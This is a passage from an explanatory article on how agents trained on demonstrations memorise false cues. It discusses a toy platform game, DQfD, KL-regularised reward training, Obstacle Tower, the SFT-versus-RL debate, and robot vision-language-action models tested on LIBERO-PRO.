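| OREO | None | Scenery and printed actions | 11.3% gain | 13.0% gain | Human here, program in the original study |
| Search over masks | Reward from play, or an expert's answers | Traces of past actions | Matches an agent without the cue in two of three Atari games | Some loss from compressing the images | Program |
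| Gaze term of Saran and colleagues | Gaze | Ignoring what the human looked at | 0.8% gain in the later comparison | 1.4% gain in the later comparison | Human |
| *GABRIL* | Gaze | Scenery and printed actions | 27.1% gain | 13.0% gain | Human |
| CIVIL | Markers and speech | Scenery | Nearly always succeeds at new positions, others under 20% | Over 80% success, others over 50% | Human and program |
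| RoboSaGA | Unrelated images | Appearance and distractors | Average gap falls from 0.60 to 0.14 | Maintained | Human |

An engineer who knows that the blocks are the problem should vary them by recording new levels or editing old ones. This is the only remedy in the table that targets the false cue specifically, and it takes little effort in a video game. If the false cue is unknown, the demonstrator's gaze or spoken explanation is probably the best guide, since either can show that the pit matters even if nobody has noticed the blocks. OREO is a reasonable choice when only the recordings are available.

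Combining remedies can help in one setting and hurt in another. An older gaze method uses dropout that mostly hides features far from where the human looked. Adding it to *GABRIL* raised the average gain in the normal Atari games from 13.0% to 22.7%, but lowered the driving score on new routes from 25.55 to 18.92.

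## Does further training on reward remove what was memorised?

Further training on reward removes a memorised cue only if relying on that cue lowers the agent's reward during training. If the training levels have nine blocks above every pit, as the demonstrations did, an agent that jumps when it sees the blocks clears every pit and gets the full return, so training doesn't correct the habit. Training on reward can also teach false cues, as it did with the *Sonic* agent that relied on the timer without ever having seen a demonstration.

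### What reward corrects in the toy game

The cloned agent from earlier has a weight of 0.1 on the pit and on each block, and jumps when the total is above 0.5. Reward training needs an agent that sometimes tries other actions, so suppose the cloned agent's probability of jumping rises smoothly with the total and is one half at 0.5. Policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, make an action more likely if it led to a better return than expected. In the toy game, they do this by changing the weights of the inputs that were on at the time.

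When the agent reaches a pit with blocks, all ten inputs are active. Their weights rise or fall together, and the blocks still account for 90% of the total weight. At a pit without blocks, only the pit's weight changes. It rises each time the agent happens to jump and clears the pit, until the agent clears bare pits reliably.

The blocks keep their weight even when reward training includes bare pits. When bare pits appeared in the recordings, cloning drove the blocks' weight to zero because its target was a total of exactly 1 at every pit. Reward training has no such target, and a total of 1.5 at a pit with blocks earns the same return as a total of 1, since the agent jumps either way. The agent therefore learns the right rule, jumping at pits, but keeps the wrong one, jumping at blocks. The blocks lose weight only if jumping at them sometimes lowers the return, for example because there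 are spikes overhead.

| Practice levels | Effect of reward training | At a bare pit | At stray blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks above every pit | Blocks keep 90% of the weight | Falls in | Jumps |
| Some bare pits | Pit's weight rises above 0.5 | Jumps | Jumps |
| Some bare pits, and some stray blocks under spikes | Pit's weight rises and the blocks' weight falls | Jumps | Runs on |

The correction can also be slow. If the agent jumps at a bare pit with probability p, the average update to the pit's weight is proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for an agent that jumps half the time and 0.0099 for one that jumps 1% of the time, so a clone that has confidently learned not to jump learns about 25 times more slowly at first. A clone that never jumps at bare pits can't learn from reward that jumping works.

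### Keeping the recordings in training

Hester and colleagues mix copying and reward throughout training. Their method, DQfD, learns a function Q(s, a) that estimates the future reward from taking action a in state s, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. In the notation of Chen, Tangkaratt and colleagues (2018), in *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration*, it minimises

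L = L_TD + λ₁L_N + λ₂L_E + λ₃‖θ‖².

- L_TD is the squared difference between Q(s, a) and a better-informed estimate, which is the reward the agent received plus the discounted value of the next state.
- L_N does the same over ten steps of actual reward, so that a reward late in a recording affects the estimates for earlier steps sooner.
- L_E is the copying term. It is positive unless the human's action has a higher estimate than every other action by a fixed margin.
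- ‖θ‖² is the penalty on large weights.

The copying term is

L_E = max_a [Q(s, a) + M·1(a ≠ a_E)] − Q(s, a_E),

where a_E is the human's action, M is the margin, and 1(a ≠ a_E) is 1 for every other action and 0 for the human's. Hester and colleagues set M to 0.8. If jumping was the human's choice and has an estimate of 2.0, while running has 1.5, the loss is 2.3 − 2.0 = 0.3. It reaches zero when the estimate for running falls to 1.2. Without this term, the agent would have no evidence about actions the human never took, and their estimates could be arbitrarily high.

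Hester and colleagues added the penalty to limit overfitting to their small demonstration sets, but set its coefficient λ₃ to only 0.00001, compared with 1 for both λ₁ and λ₂. Even a stronger penalty would not remove the cue, as the ten-weight example showed.

The agent trains on the recordings for 750,000 updates before it starts to play. It keeps the recordings permanently and continues to apply the copying term to them, but never to its own play. No recording contains a bare pit, so the copying term doesn't directly train what the agent does at one. Jumping at pits also satisfies the term just as well as jumping at blocks. If bare pits come up during play, reward can correct the agent without working against the copying term.

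DQfD's agents did move beyond their demonstrators, beating the best human recording in 14 of the 42 Atari games. In Road Runner, agents trained on reward typically find a way of scoring that differs greatly from human play. The best human recording there scored only 20,200, but DQfD still matched the agent without demonstrations in the long run. Since training and testing used the same games, though, we can't tell from these scores whether any false cues survived.

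Chen and colleagues change the timing of demonstrations by having the agent request them from the expert when its value estimates are more uncertain than in most recent steps. As with DAgger, a request at a bare pit would supply the missing example, but an agent that relies on the blocks might have too little uncertainty in its estimates to trigger one.

### Holding the agent near its clone

Another approach is to clone the human first and then train on reward, with a penalty for straying from the clone. A common form of this maximises

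E[return] − β·KL(π ‖ π_clone),

where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's action probabilities have moved from the clone's, and β sets the strength of the pull. It keeps the agent from losing the human's skill while rewards are still rare.

The pull applies wherever the agent goes, including places the human never went. There, it preserves the clone's guesses instead of the human's actions. For a single decision with rewards r(a), the best policy under this penalty is

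π(a) ∝ π_clone(a)·exp(r(a)/β).

Suppose a clone jumps with probability 0.99 wherever there are blocks and 0.01 at a bare pit. Clearing a pit earns 1, falling in earns 0, and jumping on flat ground does not affect the reward. The table shows the best policy's probability of jumping.

| β | At a pit with blocks | At a bare pit | At stray blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 3% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 7% | 99% |
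| 0.2 | Over 99.9% | 60% | 99% |
| 0.1 | Over 99.9% | 99.6% | 99% |

When the penalty for departing from the clone is strong, the agent keeps falling into bare pits even though jumping earned more reward during training. The penalty preserves the agent's reliance on the false cue along with its skill. At the stray blocks, where the agent's choice doesn't affect the reward, it keeps the clone's habit exactly, however weak the penalty.

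### The Obstacle Tower contest

The best-known success of this approach came in the 2019 Obstacle Tower Challenge, in which agents climbed a computer-generated tower of increasingly difficult floors. Unity, which ran the contest, gave entrants 100 towers for training and tested their agents on five others. The winner, Alex Nichol, cloned human play and then trained the clone with PPO. Nichol replaced PPO's usual bonus for varied actions with a KL term that kept the agent's behaviour close to the clone's.

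| Place | Entrant | Average floors climbed | Use of human play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alex Nichol | 19.4 | Cloned it, then trained on reward with a KL term |
| 2 | Compscience.org | 16.0 | Similar KL term, dropped on higher floors |
| 3 | Songbin Choi | 13.2 | Repeatedly added recordings to the agent's stored experience |
| 4 | Joe Booth | 10.8 | Added demonstrations to PPO |
| 5 | Doug Meng | 10.0 | None described |
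| 6 | UEFDL | 10.0 | Tried human replays as a side experiment |

People with no experience of video games climbed about 15 floors, and Unity's baseline agents climbed about three. Nichol's result is good evidence that an agent kept close to its cloned policy during reward training can still do well in new towers. It isn't evidence that the reward phase removed false cues, because the contest didn't include a version of the agent without that phase or without the KL term. Nichol had also trained a separate network to recognise objects such as doors and boxes, and gave the agent a record of which ones it had recently seen. This may have made the agent less likely to rely on the scenery as a cue.

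The test towers also followed the same rules as the training towers, so the test would not have shown whether an agent relied on a cue that held in all of them. Unity had tried a harder test with unfamiliar textures, shapes and lighting, but left it out of the contest because the baseline agents performed extremely badly.

*Obstacle Tower Without Human Demonstrations* (Pleines, Jitsev and colleagues, 2020) reports a later test of this kind. The researchers' agent had come seventh in a competition using PPO alone, while the top four, they say, had all added human demonstrations. They trained it again on 100 towers in three visual themes. It reached about floor 8.7 on the training towers and floor 6 on new towers in the same themes, but only about floor 1 in two themes it had never seen. Training on reward had therefore not stopped the agent from depending on the look of the tower. It always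 practised in the same three themes, so this dependence didn't reduce its reward during training.

### Learning from a single recording

Demonstrations can also help an agent without any copying at all. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, used a human recording only to choose where each practice episode started. In this Atari game, an agent pressing buttons at random earns a reward about once in half a million steps. Their method works backwards:

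1. Start the agent near the end of the recording, a single jump away from a reward, and train it with PPO.
2. When at least 20% of episodes match or beat the human's score from that point on, move the starting point slightly earlier.
3. Repeat until the agent plays from the beginning of the game.

The agent always faces a short problem, because it has already learned what comes after. In a simple test task that needs N correct actions in a row, ordinary trial and error takes on the order of 2^N steps, while this method takes on the order of N². For 20 actions, that is about a million steps compared with 400.

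The agent scored 74,500, compared with 71,500 in the recording. Much of its play mirrored the recording, but it collected extra diamonds and used a reappearing key that the researchers hadn't known about. They argue that the method can learn from one demonstration "without overfitting" because it optimises the score rather than resemblance to a human.

Their robustness tests, however, suggest that the agent had probably learned to play well only near the route it had practised. When the game repeated the agent's previous action with a probability of 25% at every frame, the average score fell to 10,000. When the agent took a random action 1% of the time, the score fell to 8,400. Up to 30 idle steps at the start did little harm, so the agent was not simply replaying a fixed list of button presses. Salimans and Chen note that such disturbances also lower human scores, though by less, and that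 their agent does not generalise as well as a person.

All these tests used the game's own rooms, so they don't show which parts of the picture the agent relied on. If a door always appears beside the same wallpaper, practice in that one game can't teach the agent which of the two matters. The method was also unreliable. It worked much less well on Gravitar and Pitfall, and OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018) reports that some runs failed on Montezuma's Revenge too.

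*Guided Exploration with Proximal Policy Optimization using a Single Demonstration* (Libardi, Dittert and De Fabritiis, 2021) drops the requirement that the game can restart from any point. The agent occasionally replays the human recording as if it had chosen those actions by chance, and PPO learns from the resulting reward. The agent also stores its own successes and replays them in the same way.

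In a simulated arena, the agent had to push boxes into a gap to make a bridge to a reward. With one human demonstration, it learned all four versions of the task to some degree. Behavioural clones trained on 100 demonstrations only occasionally earned a reward, and PPO without a demonstration never solved even the easiest version.

The agent coped well with starting positions very different from the human's, but it failed with arrangements of boxes that the recording didn't contain, even though those arrangements came up during practice. Libardi and colleagues suggest that the agent could spread out gradually from the human's starting position, since each new position was close to one it had already mastered. The box arrangements had no such intermediate steps, so the agent presumably seldom succeeded in the unfamiliar ones and had little reward to learn from. Separating the cue from the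 cause in the practice levels is therefore not enough unless the agent also succeeds in those levels occasionally.

### Practising on many levels

Reward training has its best chance of removing what was memorised in procedurally generated levels, which a program can produce in any number. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (Andres, Schäfer and colleagues, 2023) combined cloning with PPO in simple maze tasks and in two platform games from the Procgen benchmark. The demonstrations came from a trained program, not a human.

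Further training on reward can turn a narrow clone into a much broader agent. In the mazes, the demonstrations covered between 68 and 296 levels, while reward training used 10,000. Before that training, the clones did poorly over the full range of levels. In one task their return started at about 0.4, and PPO raised it to around 0.92, the best achievable. These returns were measured on the training levels, but in these mazes training on even 1,000 levels is enough to make scores on new levels similar.

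Reward training can also erase skills the clone learned from demonstrations. In a harder maze with many rooms, some clones started with returns of 0.1 or 0.2 and soon fell to zero. The agent had 240 steps to finish, and a good route took about 93. A clone that nearly reached the goal received no reward, so PPO got no signal to preserve its partial skill. Doubling the time limit led to success with even the weakest demonstrations. Alternating between cloning and PPO updates also solved the problem, without changing the task.

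The demonstrations' variety mattered more than their quality. Agents given a few near-perfect demonstrations often did worse than agents given mediocre ones, because the near-perfect ones came mostly from short, easy levels. When Andres and colleagues took both kinds from the same 20 levels, the difference in performance almost disappeared.

In the Procgen game Climber, the demonstrations came from just two to four levels, and cloning them first made the agent worse than PPO alone. The researchers then kept only one recording per level, which made the demonstrations more varied, and trained the agent on these alongside PPO. The number of training levels that the agent solved at least once, out of 200, rose from 195 to 198 in Climber and from 150 to 192 in the other game, Ninja. These counts measure whether the agent found solutions during training, not whether it generalised, and 200 levels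 is far below the 10,000 or more that Procgen agents need to close the gap between training and test performance.

Andres and colleagues also cite a comparison on Procgen between PPO, cloning and offline reinforcement learning, which learns from the rewards in a fixed set of recordings without any new play. PPO generalised better than the other two, which both relied on recordings. This is consistent with the toy game, where every pit in the recordings has blocks. Adding rewards to those recordings gives the agent no bare pits to learn from, but playing new levels can.

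### Letting the pull fade

If the pull towards the human's behaviour helps early in training and hurts later, it could be weakened as training goes on, for example by lowering β.

Several of these projects also reduced the influence of the demonstrations. The second-placed Obstacle Tower team dropped its KL term on higher floors, and Salimans and Chen's agent finished its training without the recording. Libardi and colleagues' agent phases out the human recording more gradually. At first, it replays the recording in 10% of episodes. After 50 successes of its own, it replays a recording in 40% of episodes but chooses among 51 of them, so the human's comes up in less than 1% of episodes. In the hardest games, however, DQfD's agent drew on the recordings more often as training went on.

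Fading out the demonstrations' influence can happen too soon, as the collapse in the many-room maze shows. It also can't remove a habit that doesn't lower the reward, such as jumping at stray blocks, because it gives the agent no reason to stop.

There is little evidence on the best schedule for lowering β. The second-placed Obstacle Tower team said it hadn't had time to measure what each part of its method contributed. An engineer could lower β in small steps while tracking the return on two sets of levels, one with blocks above the pits and one without. If the return dropped on the levels with blocks, the agent would be losing its skill, and β should go back up. If the return stayed low on the levels without blocks as β decreased, the practice levels would probably need more bare pits.

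### Does supervised training memorise more than reward training?

Researchers disagree about the same question in language models. Developers commonly train these models to reproduce example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then train them on reward. Supervised fine-tuning is essentially behavioural cloning with text as the action.

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) took a model that had already had some supervised training and gave one copy more supervised training and another copy PPO, with equal computation. In one task, a card game, the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model had to find its way through a city, using compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule.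 The researchers also tested the models with cards of a different colour and in a different city. The table gives scores in per cent, which for the change of directions are the share of correct single steps.

| What changed in the test | Starting model | More supervised training | Reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text only | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card values, with images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
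| Directions, text only | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Directions, with images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Card colour | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| City | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

Supervised training made the model worse in every changed test, and reward training made it better. In the card game, the size of the improvement depended on how many attempts the model got during reward training, with feedback on each answer. With ten attempts, its score under the changed card values rose by 5.99 percentage points, but with one attempt it rose by only 0.48.

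When Chu and colleagues applied reward training to a model that had already had too much supervised training, the model kept applying the old card values. The toy game would lead us to expect this, because face cards were worth 10 throughout practice, so a model could ignore the stated rule without penalty. Reward training did preserve the flexibility of a model that still had it.

Supervised training was still necessary. Without it, the starting model rambled and reward training failed completely.

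*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) attributes poor generalisation to the training examples instead of the training method. In Chu and colleagues' supervised data, the rule in the prompt never changed, so the model could learn to ignore it. Lin, Sang and colleagues tested this with Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, using demonstrations from a search program. After training the model on the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", they told it to answer with numbers but scored it by the old commands. It did about as well as in training, so it could still solve the puzzles but was ignoring the new instruction.

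They then replaced the four commands with random words in every training example and stated each word's meaning in the prompt. The model followed unfamiliar instructions far better, and its performance on the original task stayed high. This is the language-model equivalent of recording some pits without blocks, and it required no reward.

Supervised models trained only on answers still did badly on harder puzzles, such as larger grids with more boxes. Adding written reasoning to the examples helped a lot, and with both changes the supervised models matched or beat reward-trained models on these tasks.

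In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the comparison is also unfair because the two methods use different amounts of data. They trained models on mathematics and tested them on other kinds of reasoning. Reward training raised the average score on those other tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised training on one correct solution per problem did worse, but reward training had produced eight attempts per problem. Supervised training did nearly as well when it used as many correct solutions as reward training had found, about 39,000. It matched reward training when the incorrect attempts were added, for about 138,000 examples in all, and a mixture of examples from two different models did better. Larger sets contained more of the rare solution methods, and the models used those methods on the new tasks.

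Other recent work is divided. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that earlier comparisons varied in important ways. Chu and colleagues, for instance, trained without long written reasoning. Many comparisons also measured whether a model kept its old abilities, which is a different question from whether it gained new ones. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that handle images and text, accepts that reward training generalises better and tries to close the gap by filtering the supervised examples.

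The critics have shown that supervised training can avoid memorisation, but their best examples depended on reward training. Lin and colleagues took their written reasoning from a model that had already been trained on reward. In Hou and colleagues' best mixture, 90% of the examples came from a reward-trained version of the same model. The result with random command words is the cleaner counterexample, because those demonstrations came from a search program.

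The dispute matters less than it seems for an agent that learns from a few human recordings. Supervised training caught up when it had 138,000 varied examples, which is too many to record by hand. Practice on reward is an easy way to get variety, as long as the levels vary too. It works best on a clone that hasn't trained for too long on the recordings, because that clone is more likely to try jumping at a bare pit.

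## Do large robot models trained on demonstrations still memorise?

Large robot models still memorise when engineers fine-tune them on narrow demonstrations. Several models that succeed more than 90% of the time on a popular benchmark fail almost every time once an object is moved. But models trained on the same demonstrations can differ a lot in which cues they follow.

### How engineers build these models

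A vision-language-action model is a large robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Engineers usually start with a vision-language model already trained on huge numbers of images and texts. They train it on robot demonstrations from many sources, then fine-tune it on demonstrations of the tasks they want done. In most cases, a person recorded the demonstrations by operating the robot. Both rounds of training are usually behavioural cloning with an instruction added to the observation, so the model can still learn to rely on a false cue as well as the real cause.

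OpenVLA outputs movements as tokens, much as a language model outputs words. π0 and π0.5 instead use a second network, the action expert, to generate a short sequence of movements from random noise, as some of Cowling's policies did.

There were good reasons to expect scale to prevent memorisation. A vision-language model can already find a named object in a picture, so a robot built on one should be able to reach for a bottle wherever the bottle is. Bigger data sets should also contain more examples that contradict any false cue. Xing, Luo and colleagues note in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) that Open X-Embodiment, a pooled collection of robot data, holds over a million episodes. They report that vision-language models that generalise well typically train on fewer images than that.

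### What happens when an object moves

LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, with 50 human demonstrations of each task. Its standard test uses the same tasks, scenes and instructions as the demonstrations, and shifts the objects' starting positions so slightly that a person would hardly notice. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changed the scenes more, usually one aspect at a time. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over LIBERO's four groups of tasks.

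| What changed | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97 | 92 | 97 |
| Look of the objects | 93 | 91 | 96 |
| Wording of the instruction | 97 | 91 | 96 |
| Surroundings | 68 | 39 | 53 |
| Positions of the objects | 0 | Under 1 | 21 |
| The task itself | 0 | 0 | Under 1 |

The high scores on tests with restyled objects and reworded instructions are weak evidence that the model has learned a general strategy. The object is in its usual place in these tests, so a model that replays a memorised movement would also succeed.

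When Zhou and colleagues moved objects by increasing distances, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 dropped to zero beyond 0.2 units, which is probably about 20 centimetres. π0.5 still succeeded sometimes up to about 0.4 units. The arm typically reached for where the object had been in the demonstrations.

The researchers also altered a single scene in which the robot had to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the bottle with a can of soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the gripper closed on empty air. Replacing the instruction with meaningless letters barely changed the movement. These are illustrative cases, not success rates, but the robot behaved like an agent that jumps at the old spot after someone has moved the pit.

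The near-zero scores for new tasks are less reliable than the collapse in success after objects move. Singh and Kanjilal (2026) found in *RageVLA* that the new-task scores depend on which instruction the tester gives the model. π0.5 succeeds about 26% of the time when given the instruction stored in the new task's own file. Later researchers who reran the moved-object test also found success near zero for several models.

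### Many small data sets

Xing and colleagues argue that a million episodes didn't prevent this because the pooled collection is made up of largely separate datasets. Each laboratory records a few tasks in a few scenes with its own cameras, and its images barely overlap with those from other laboratories. Xing and colleagues compared image features across 27 parts of Open X-Embodiment and found far less variety within each part than in ordinary image collections.

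A model can then use the scenery to work out which laboratory a recording came from, and so which task to perform. In one test, three models trained on the collection were told to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one part of the data. All three tried to pick up a can of Coke, which is a task that appears only in another part.

The mathematics is short. Let u be what matters to the task, such as the object's position and the instruction, and let v be something irrelevant, such as the camera viewpoint. Suppose two data sets of equal size share no values of u or v, and that u and v are independent within each. The viewpoint then reveals which data set a recording belongs to, which is one bit of information about the task. The correlation, as a share of the average entropy of u and v, is

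4 / (C + 4),

where C adds up the entropies of u and v within the two data sets. If each laboratory recorded one task from one viewpoint, C is 0 and the share is 1, so the viewpoint gives away the task completely. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints in each laboratory, C is 8 and the share falls to a third. Even then, the viewpoint still reveals that one bit. To remove it, the laboratories' tasks or viewpoints have to overlap.

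Xing and colleagues studied this by building pairs of small data sets in LIBERO, each with its own range of viewpoints and its own object positions. They then tested models on each set's viewpoints combined with the other set's object positions. Three kinds of policy, including the pretrained π0, could go from relying entirely on the viewpoint to succeeding some of the time when the viewpoints within each set became more varied or the two sets became more alike.

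More variety can also make a model perform worse. When the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, each viewpoint became a false cue to the task, and success for one model fell to zero.

On a real robot, π0 learned from demonstrations of one object recorded from one camera position and another object recorded from a second. With the pairings swapped, it succeeded in 20% of attempts. Adding demonstrations of a third object, recorded from both positions, raised success to 75% and eliminated wrong-task errors. Generating artificial images of each scene from the other camera's position raised success to 55%. The third object breaks the link between the viewpoint and the action, as a few bare pits do in the platform game.

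### Following the scene or following the words

A robot that reaches for an object's old position could be responding to the familiar scene or to the object's name in the instruction. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, distinguished between these explanations in six models fine-tuned on LIBERO's human demonstrations. They recorded where the gripper first closed, which shows where the arm was heading even if the task failed.

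In one test, the scene stayed the same but the instruction named a different object in it. OpenVLA-OFT (a later version of OpenVLA), SmolVLA and TurboVLA ignored the new instruction and went to the scene's usual target. The instruction itself had become a false cue for π0, its variant π0-FAST and, in most attempts, π0.5, which went to where the newly named object had stood in the demonstrations where it was the target, even though it was now somewhere else.

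The researchers then looked at attention, the weights that determine how strongly one part of the network draws on another. When they moved a wine bottle, the attention from the words "wine bottle" followed it to its new position in π0.5 but not in π0. Yet π0.5 still usually reached for the old place. Attention can't show by itself whether the arm uses that information, so they blocked two routes through the network and counted how often π0.5 reached the moved object in 200 attempts:

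| What they blocked | Reached the moved object |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 29 |
| The route from the instruction through the image to the movement | 0 |
| The direct route from the instruction to the movement | 64 |

So π0.5 does use the object's position, but the direct route usually overrides it. In the original scenes, 199 of 200 reaches still succeeded with the direct route blocked, because the remembered position matches the real one.

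The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose needs no retraining. At each step in generating a movement, they compute how the prediction v changes when they block each route. If v_g is the contribution of the object's name through the image and v_d is the contribution of the direct route, they use

v + 5v_g − v_d

in place of v. On one group of tasks with moved objects, this raised success from 16.6% to 40.8%, while success on the original tasks fell only from 96.7% to 95.2%. An alternative method strengthens the influence of the whole instruction, which amplifies both routes together. It did nothing for success on those moved objects and lowered success on the original tasks to 87.7%.

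The correction can't supply an ability the model lacks. When the correct object was a bottle of barbecue sauce, π0.5's attention didn't favour it, and the correction didn't help.

### Scrubbing visual cues

Models that follow the scene rather than the instruction need a different remedy. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) trained models on two LIBERO tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint, and then swapped the viewpoints. π0 and π0.5 performed the wrong task in nearly every attempt.

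To find where the cue entered, they used attention knockout. They stopped the part of the network that produces movements from using the image or the instruction, one layer at a time, and measured whether its internal state moved closer to its usual state for the instructed task or for the task that matched the viewpoint. The image pushed the state towards the wrong task in the early layers. In SmolVLA, the instruction corrected this in later layers, but in models prone to the error the correction was weak or reversed.

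SmolVLA never performed the wrong task, even though it is much smaller than π0. Replacing SmolVLA's vision-language model with one that scores higher on general benchmarks made it more likely to perform the wrong task, so the training data don't fully determine what a model relies on.

The remedy, called task scrubbing, adds a small classifier during training that predicts the task from the image features. The classifier learns to predict the task accurately, while training changes the image features to make its predictions worse. Because the features keep shifting, the instruction becomes a more reliable indicator of the task. The table shows success rates in per cent.

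| Model | Swapped viewpoints, before | Swapped viewpoints, after | Original pairings, before | Original pairings, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10 | 73 | 62 | 74 |
| MiniVLA | 0 | 26 | 50 | 44 |
| π0 | 0 | 48 | 70 | 69 |
| π0.5 | 0 | 28 | 66 | 45 |

SmolVLA and π0 kept their original skill, but π0.5 lost much of it, and one of its three training runs still performed the wrong task about 90% of the time. In another simulation, where a program generated the demonstrations and background colour was the cue, scrubbing lowered π0.5's success rate on the original pairings from 97% to 57%. On a real robot that had to place a cup, a SmolVLA variant's success rate with the cues swapped rose from 0% to 100%, while its success rate on the original pairings fell by only 2.5 percentage points.

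These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because Gerigk and colleagues chose how strongly to scrub based partly on results in swapped scenes. An engineer who doesn't know the false cue couldn't do that. The method has also been tested on only two tasks at a time.

They also tried penalising attention to the image. By their measure, π0 then drew mostly on the instruction, but it still performed the wrong task 68% of the time. This is another reason not to treat attention as a measure of what drives an action.

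### More demonstrations or different ones?

In *PerturBot*, Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) compared adding more demonstrations with changing what the demonstrations contain. They fine-tuned π0.5 on demonstrations of a real robot placing objects in containers, and tested it on 50 new layouts. It succeeded in 42% of the layouts with 500 demonstrations and 48% with 1,000.

They found that the fine-tuned model relied on patterns that appear in almost all successful demonstrations. The operator reaches for the target, so it fills the wrist camera's view, and another object held near that camera can divert the arm. The gripper always lifts after it closes, so the robot may lift even when it has grasped nothing. An object's name may always appear with the same verb, so a robot that has only picked up a bowl may grasp it when asked to push it.

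PerturBot changes the training data in three ways:

- It inserts a distracting object into the wrist camera's images, away from the path of the grasp, so the recorded movement remains correct.
- It writes more detailed instructions that specify, for example, which hand grasps which object and where the object is.
- It adds pieces of random movements and failed attempts, each labelled with what the robot actually did.

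| Training data | Success |
|---|---|
| 500 demonstrations | 42% |
| 1,000 demonstrations | 48% |
| 500, with image noise and random omissions | 44% |
| 500, with distracting objects | 52% |
| 500, with distracting objects and detailed instructions | 64% |
| 500, with all three changes | 84% |

With only 50 test layouts, the difference between 42% and 48% could easily be chance, but the rise to 84% is too large to be chance. The distractors also have to leave the correct action unchanged. When the researchers placed them anywhere in the image, including in the gripper's path, success was 40%.

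To locate the model's reliance, Liu and colleagues made two kinds of edit to its inputs. Some edits should leave the movement the same, such as adding a distractor. Others should change it by a known amount, such as naming another object. If R is how much the model responds to the irrelevant edits and S is how much of the required change it makes, the score for each kind of cue is

2S(1 − R) / (S + 1 − R).

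A model that ignores its camera scores 0 because S = 0, even though its R of 0 looks ideal. A model with R = 0.2 and S = 0.5 scores 0.62. Across 36 trained models, this score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how well the models avoided these errors on the real robot, compared with 0.31 for ordinary task success. Doubling the number of demonstrations barely changed the score.

The full method reduced the robot's mistakes without making it less responsive. The robot went for a distractor in 20% of trials, down from 68%, but still chose the same object 90% of the time when the instruction named it. It lifted after an empty grasp 24% of the time, down from 82%, and after a secure grasp 92% of the time, down from 94%. In a separate simulation of 50 two-armed tasks, models trained only on tidy scenes improved from 70.7% to 73.4% in tidy scenes and from 46.0% to 58.2% in cluttered, varied ones.

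### Do newer models pass?

Newer models do better, but none passes every test. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Where, Preserving How*, tested two recent models, X-VLA and GR00T N1.7, on LIBERO tasks with one element changed, such as a familiar object with a new destination. X-VLA fell from 97.6% on the original tasks to 20.6% on the changed ones, and GR00T N1.7 fell from 94.6% to 13.0%. π0.5 scored 39.0% on the changed tasks.

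The same work found that the models often kept their local skills. When a separate program guided the arm close to the correct object and then handed back control, the model could often finish the job, which raised the success rate by up to 56.8 percentage points in simulation. However, *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a model that did worse after objects moved even though it received the target's exact location, because it couldn't adapt its movements to the new positions.

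Models score much higher on milder tests. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varies seven aspects of the scenes, including lighting, camera position and layout. π0.5 succeeds in 84.4% of these tests, according to *CogACT2* (2026). A newer model in *E0.5* (2026) scored 85.6% on the layout changes in LIBERO-Plus but only 23.1% on LIBERO-PRO's tests with moved objects. How far the objects move probably explains much of the difference. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, π0.5 reached every target that had moved less than 20 centimetres, but only 24% of those that had moved more than 30.

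*Beyond Which* (2026) reports 62.2% on LIBERO-PRO as a whole for a model that also uses distance and shape information, 8.9 percentage points above the model it builds on. Singh and Kanjilal report 72% for RageVLA, compared with 53% for π0.5. Their program took LIBERO's human demonstrations, moved and rotated every object, and adjusted the arm's path to keep the same position relative to the object. It discarded any result that failed in simulation, which left about 130,000 training examples.

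RageVLA also receives an explicit list of objects and their positions. Shuffling the positions in that list while leaving the camera images unchanged reduced success on one group of tasks from 96.5% to 21.5%, so the policy depends on the positions. It still succeeded 86.5% of the time when the target was moved 28 centimetres, but it averaged only 55% across all the tests with moved objects or new tasks.

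*Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a general reasoning model with reward alone, using no demonstrations. The model writes out its reasoning before each movement. On new tasks in familiar scenes, it succeeded 57.4% of the time. The paper compares this with 0.75% for π0.5, but the 26% from the later re-evaluation is probably a fairer figure. On LIBERO's original tasks, the model succeeded 74.4% of the time, well below the models that cloned human demonstrations. These results don't show how much of the flexibility comes from reward, because the model is also far larger and reasons in text.

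### Is the benchmark too narrow?

Singh and Kanjilal raise a serious objection to treating LIBERO-PRO as a test of the models. LIBERO's 50 demonstrations of a task all have nearly the same layout, so the rules "reach for the bottle" and "reach for this spot" fit them equally well. A model's failure would then reflect the demonstrations it was trained on, whatever the model's size.

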